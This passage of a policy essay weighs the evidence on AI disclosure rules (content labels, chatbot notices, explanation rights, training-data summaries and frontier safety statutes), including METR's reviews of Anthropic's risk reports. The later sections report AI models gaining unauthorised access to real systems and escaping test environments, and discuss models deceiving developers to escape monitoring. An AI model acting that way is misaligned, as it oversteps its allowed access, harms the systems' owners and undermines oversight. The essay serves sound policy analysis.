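A clear label can inform nearly everyone without changing their opinions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants saw the argument with a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label.

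Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% thought AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those shown no label. But the messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made almost no difference to that. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so a large effect is unlikely. The label also didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

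That result is weaker evidence against labels than it may look. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it, so readers who learned who the author was and were still convinced may have been reasoning well. The label also described the model as an expert, which a label required by law would not do. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) covers other experiments with mixed results, including one in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named AI rather than a human as the author.

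People seem to trust labelled content somewhat less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of British adults, which should represent the public better than the volunteer panels in most earlier work. Half saw an article with an AI label and half without. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited wider effects.

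Lower trust helps only if people trust the right posts less. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to each judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each half included some posts with photographs and others with AI images. One group saw no labels, one saw accurate labels, and one saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

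Labeling AI images slightly increased how often people rejected the false claims shown with them, from 82.1% to 84.9%. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images and more likely to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs.

The researchers combined these effects into a standard measure of how well people separate true claims from false ones. If H is the share of true claims a person accepts and F is the share of false claims they accept, the measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts each share into a score on the normal curve. Guessing gives a score of zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop was small and only just reached statistical significance, but lawmakers were hoping for an improvement.

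Participants apparently took "AI-generated" to mean "false", although the label only described how the picture was made. A cropped or miscaptioned photograph can mislead people just as badly but would get no label.

Research on fact-checking warnings has found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people trust unmarked items more because other items have warnings. According to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy, which casts doubt on the public education campaigns that Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend. But they also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested AI labels on news headlines, so the effect may depend on whether the label is on a picture or text.

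Incomplete labelling makes the problem worse. In the group that saw mistaken labels, a third of the AI images had no label. Participants in that group caught fewer of the false claims that came with AI images than participants who saw accurate labels. In the August audit, two-thirds of the deepfakes in risky contexts had no label.

Some companies also restrict the content they label, which makes it hard to measure the label's own effect. The music streaming service Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1–3% of streams, which could be because listeners see the label and choose something else, or because they rarely come across the tracks. To isolate the label's effect, Deezer would have to recommend the same tracks to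 some listeners with the label and to others without it.

### Chatbot notices

Article 50 also requires companies to design conversational AI systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), the aim is to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

American states have gone further for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing friendship or romance. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least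 every three hours while it continues, whatever the user's age.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine can greatly change their behavior. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when it identified itself at the start of the call.

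Chatbot notices may have a bigger effect than labels because the other party's identity matters more in a conversation. A reader can judge a policy argument on its contents, while a customer on the phone has to decide whether to trust the caller and whether to stay on the line.

But the experiment measured purchases, not whether customers were better off afterwards, so the drop in sales doesn't show that they made better decisions. Some may have avoided a product they didn't need, and others may have hung up on a good offer.

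A laboratory game shows more clearly how disclosure might harm the people who receive it. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better over time if they cooperate. Bots that passed as human were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate. They lost this advantage when people knew they were bots and became more suspicious of them, even though cooperating would have served those people well.

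This doesn't settle whether the law should require notices. Many people would want to know they were confiding in a machine, even if knowing made the conversation less useful. A notice can also correct a dangerous mistake, such as believing that they are talking to a human who would call for help in an emergency. These are good reasons for an initial notice, but weaker reasons to repeat it to someone who already knows.

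Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful. Most users of companion chatbots know that they are talking to software. Some confide in it because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip, so the reminders could encourage the attachment that lawmakers want to discourage. They could also hurt isolated users by reminding them that their main source of comfort isn't a person.

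Some experimental evidence supports the second worry. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from AI. We can't tell from this what a reminder does after months of daily conversation.

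Defenders of the reminders can reply that knowing a fact is different from keeping it in mind, especially for a child several hours into an emotional conversation. California's reminders also tell minors to take a break, which might help even if telling them the chatbot isn't human does not. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which doesn't depend on the user acting on a notice. A trial could test the break message and the "not human" message separately, and should measure users' distress as well as their time online.

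### Explanation rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The EU Court of Justice clarified what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

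The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might comply by telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

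Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR right can miss because a human made the final choice. When someone relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects a person, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It also depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin.

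Colorado's 2024 AI Act was more demanding. When a company used AI in an unfavourable decision about matters such as jobs, loans or housing, the act as passed required it to give the reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, and it faced litigation in 2026.

The best-known argument against relying on such rights is Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). It warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information and leaves them to protect themselves. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to challenge an algorithm, much as they lack the time to read privacy notices. An individual explanation also reveals little about whether a system discriminates against a group, since a rejected applicant can't see how the system treated everyone else. Edwards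 and Veale wanted to rely more on duties that apply even if nobody complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it.

The comparison with privacy notices is imperfect because an explanation concerns something that has just happened to one person, who may have a strong reason to read it. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) proposed a form of explanation that people can understand without technical knowledge. A lender might say that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. An applicant who earns £45,000 would then know to dispute the income figure.

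People have won cases with these rights, though often with help. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions, including some that had led to drivers losing their accounts. A drivers' union and a workers' data organisation supported the claims. This fits Edwards and Veale's point that individuals have limited resources, but it also shows that an organisation can use individuals' rights to challenge a company.

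Little of this matters if companies don't produce the disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law doesn't require them to give rejected applicants an explanation.

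For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these disclosures from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have broken the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test, and outsiders can't easily check.

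The city did not check compliance very well either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Because so few applicants seem to get a notice, Local Law 144 provides little evidence about what they do with one. It does show how easily disclosure can fail when companies decide for themselves whether the duty applies to them.

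### How the three compare

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's overload effect hardly affects labels and chatbot notices, because each contains a single fact that most people can grasp. But that fact is often a poor guide to the decision people face. A reader who knows that a picture is AI-generated still doesn't know whether the caption is true, and a customer who knows that a caller is a machine still doesn't know whether the loan is a good one. A well-written explanation is much more relevant because it gives the reason for a decision the person may want to challenge. It can still fail to help if the company doesn't provide it or the person lacks the means to act on it.

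The accumulation problem is worst for labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram using risk-related terms, and 19% of the posts they found already had a label. Labelling more AI pictures would make it safer to assume that an unlabelled picture is not AI-generated, but people would also have many more labels to scroll past. Most people are refused a loan or a job far less often than they see an AI picture, so they are more likely to read an explanation of a refusal than a label.

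## Whether published documentation and safety reports change what AI developers do

Model documentation, training-data summaries and safety reports are mostly read by professionals. A researcher or regulator may compare dozens of them and get better at it with practice, unlike most mortgage borrowers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is about lay readers, so it applies less directly here. They largely leave out securities filings for the same reason. Their complaints about lawmakers and disclosers still apply, since a legislature can ask for the wrong facts and a company can answer vaguely. Lawmakers mainly hope that developers will behave differently once outsiders can see what they do.

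### Model cards and the transparency index

Two proposals from 2018 shaped most AI documentation. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested "model cards", short documents giving a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested similar "datasheets" for datasets, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry. Developers adopted both voluntarily, and the largest developers now publish much longer versions when they release a model.

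Developers often leave out the parts of their documentation that would help a cautious user most. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers most often filled in the section on training and least often those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. Some users apparently notice the cards, but download counts don't measure whether they chose more suitable models.

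For the largest companies, the best measure is an index, compiled by researchers since 2023, that scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, testing, policies and other matters. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). New criteria and companies in the index may explain part of the fall. Companies tend to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but say much less about their methods or whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

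The index seems to have made companies reveal more, at least for a while. Much of the 2024 rise in scores came from facts that developers first made public while the researchers were scoring the companies. But the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The scores also measure openness rather than conduct, so a developer that openly described careless testing could outscore one that tested carefully but kept its methods secret.

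### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to illustrate three gaps between what such laws promise and what they achieve.

The "specification gap" is the mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it requires companies to disclose. Suppose a writer wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to state whether its datasets include copyrighted material, but a "yes" doesn't tell her whether they include her book. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. They found no current policy that requires this.

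Questioning a model won't establish whether it trained on a particular passage. A model can train on a passage and never reproduce it, or produce one word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments from elsewhere.

The gap widened as the bill went through the legislature. Supporters argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Opponents objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators then changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. They also narrowed the bill to generative AI, although the California Labor Federation had backed it because it was concerned about systems that evaluate workers and job applicants, many of which aren't generative.

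The resulting disclosures vary in detail. OpenAI's short document lists broad categories of sources, such as public data, partners' data, users' contributions and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and admitted that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

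xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued instead. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution, and that the law never makes clear how consumers would benefit. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. OpenAI's and Google's statements weaken the trade-secret argument in practice, because it's hard to see what a competitor could learn from them.

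An "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. AB 2013, California's law on disclosing AI training data, names no agency to enforce it and provides for no audits. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, and couldn't collect penalties. But a candid summary of the training data could help a copyright owner bring a much larger claim, so a developer might sensibly decide that disclosing too little carries less financial risk.

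Reformers often call for "nutrition labels" for AI, but Shen and colleagues point out that the United States enforces food labeling rules weakly. In a 1994 sample, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, as did the Agriculture Department. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue over such labels, although competitors do.

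The salad-dressing sales suggest that weak enforcement didn't make food labels useless. But a rival or a newspaper can check a label by having the dressing tested in a laboratory, and outsiders have no comparable test for a training-data summary. AB 2013 therefore depends more on official inspection than food labelling does, yet it provides for less of it.

Even an accurate, well-enforced disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects may have no better company to switch to. Developers can also comply by over-warning. When American law began requiring food makers to declare sesame, sesame appeared on more ingredient lists, because companies risk little by over-reporting an allergen. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects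 the company.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) would have lawmakers ask, before writing any such rule, whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost and whether companies can comply at all. AB 2013 does badly on the first question. Legislators hoped it would help reduce bias, for example, but a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, and can also build a biased model from representative data. A summary of the data is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat people. Results from bias tests of the model would be more relevant.

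Guha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they thought controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better than controls on language models. Their evidence that models added little to Wikipedia is now out of date. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has since seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biological weapons work.

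### What the frontier safety statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also protects employees working on these risks who report serious dangers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

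New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to send regulators a safety framework and a report on each model.

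| Law | What the public sees | What only government receives | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar framework and model reports | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
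| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument hardly applies to the confidential reports, because the two exclude information that helps the government regulate. Those reports can still fail if officials lack the expertise to use them or if the law requires too little. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

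Those definitions can leave out events that most people would want officials to hear about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

SB 53's publication requirements go further than an ordinary disclosure rule, because the largest developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Swire thought a similar duty had made American banks examine how they handled data. But having to follow what it publishes also gives a company a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of promising less by writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its existing safety policy, with no binding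 provisions on models used inside the company. He also criticised Anthropic for removing from the older policy its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the group read OpenAI's published framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Without the published framework, the group could not have made its complaint, but OpenAI had written the disputed wording itself. Only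 the attorney general can take such a complaint to court.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best test of the intermediary argument is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 65 pages on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Few members of the public would read that much, but METR's staff did, and they also saw material Anthropic left out of the public version.

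In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Unpublished examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

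In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

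Specialists did read the reports, and they found problems that public readers could not have found themselves. That supports the intermediary argument, but it also shows how much specialists depend on the access developers give them. Anthropic showed METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal data from training, and made researchers available to interpret the figures. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which may be true but is also convenient for the company. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access.

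Some detail also failed to reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned only well-specified tasks, and its staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

### Whether any developer changed course

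Outside review has probably changed what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) assessed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version in March, and expected the public text to follow the revision. METR and Anthropic had a similar exchange over a report on automated research, and METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of that report in May.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic made a more consequential statement in an amended securities filing, saying that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR may have influenced the timing. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and the penalties for misleading investors under securities law are far heavier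 than those for a misleading safety report under SB 53.

Evidence of changes in conduct is harder to interpret than evidence of changes in documents. A month after disclosing the July break-ins, Anthropic described changes to its security and alignment practices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of such incidents. A company that finds its models breaking into other people's computers has good reasons to act even if nobody else knows. Publicity may have made the response faster or larger, but these accounts give no way to separate its effect from that of the incidents.

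Disclosure can also prompt governments to act. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Investigations would put real pressure on the two companies. Other developers would also learn that volunteering bad news hurts the company that does it, which is a good argument for making incident reports compulsory and defining incidents broadly.

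### Whether disclosure displaces stronger rules

Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspect that companies accept disclosure to avoid something stricter. The history of California's AI bills partly fits this. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener, which kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the ban and the audits.

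The order of events counts against a simple version of the claim. The stronger bill had already failed when legislators passed the weaker one, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. If that's true, at least one regulated company wasn't using disclosure to avoid stricter rules.

New York is a better example for the critics, because a disclosure statute there replaced a stronger rule that both chambers had approved. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 included a prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that they amend it, and the amended version follows California's SB 53 and omits the prohibition. SB 53 had given her a ready-made milder alternative, though she might have vetoed the stricter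 bill without it.

Disclosure laws haven't ended demands for stronger rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training, all of which go well beyond publishing a safety plan. These are still proposals, and displacement could also happen at the federal level. An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

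Defenders of disclosure argue that governments can't write good safety standards until they know more. Guha and colleagues recommend starting with measures such as adverse event reporting, so that officials can learn about emerging risks that companies currently understand better. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a coauthor of the paper, later helped lead the expert group Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The group's 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Some of this learning seems to be happening. According to Cotra, the reported incidents, together with faster AI progress, helped persuade some researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down soon.

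Cotra also thinks talk of auditing companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make their safety claims in a form outsiders can verify. On this view, researchers need to see the underlying evidence to develop those methods. That is an argument for strengthening current disclosure laws, since SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps individual incident reports confidential. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of those reports.
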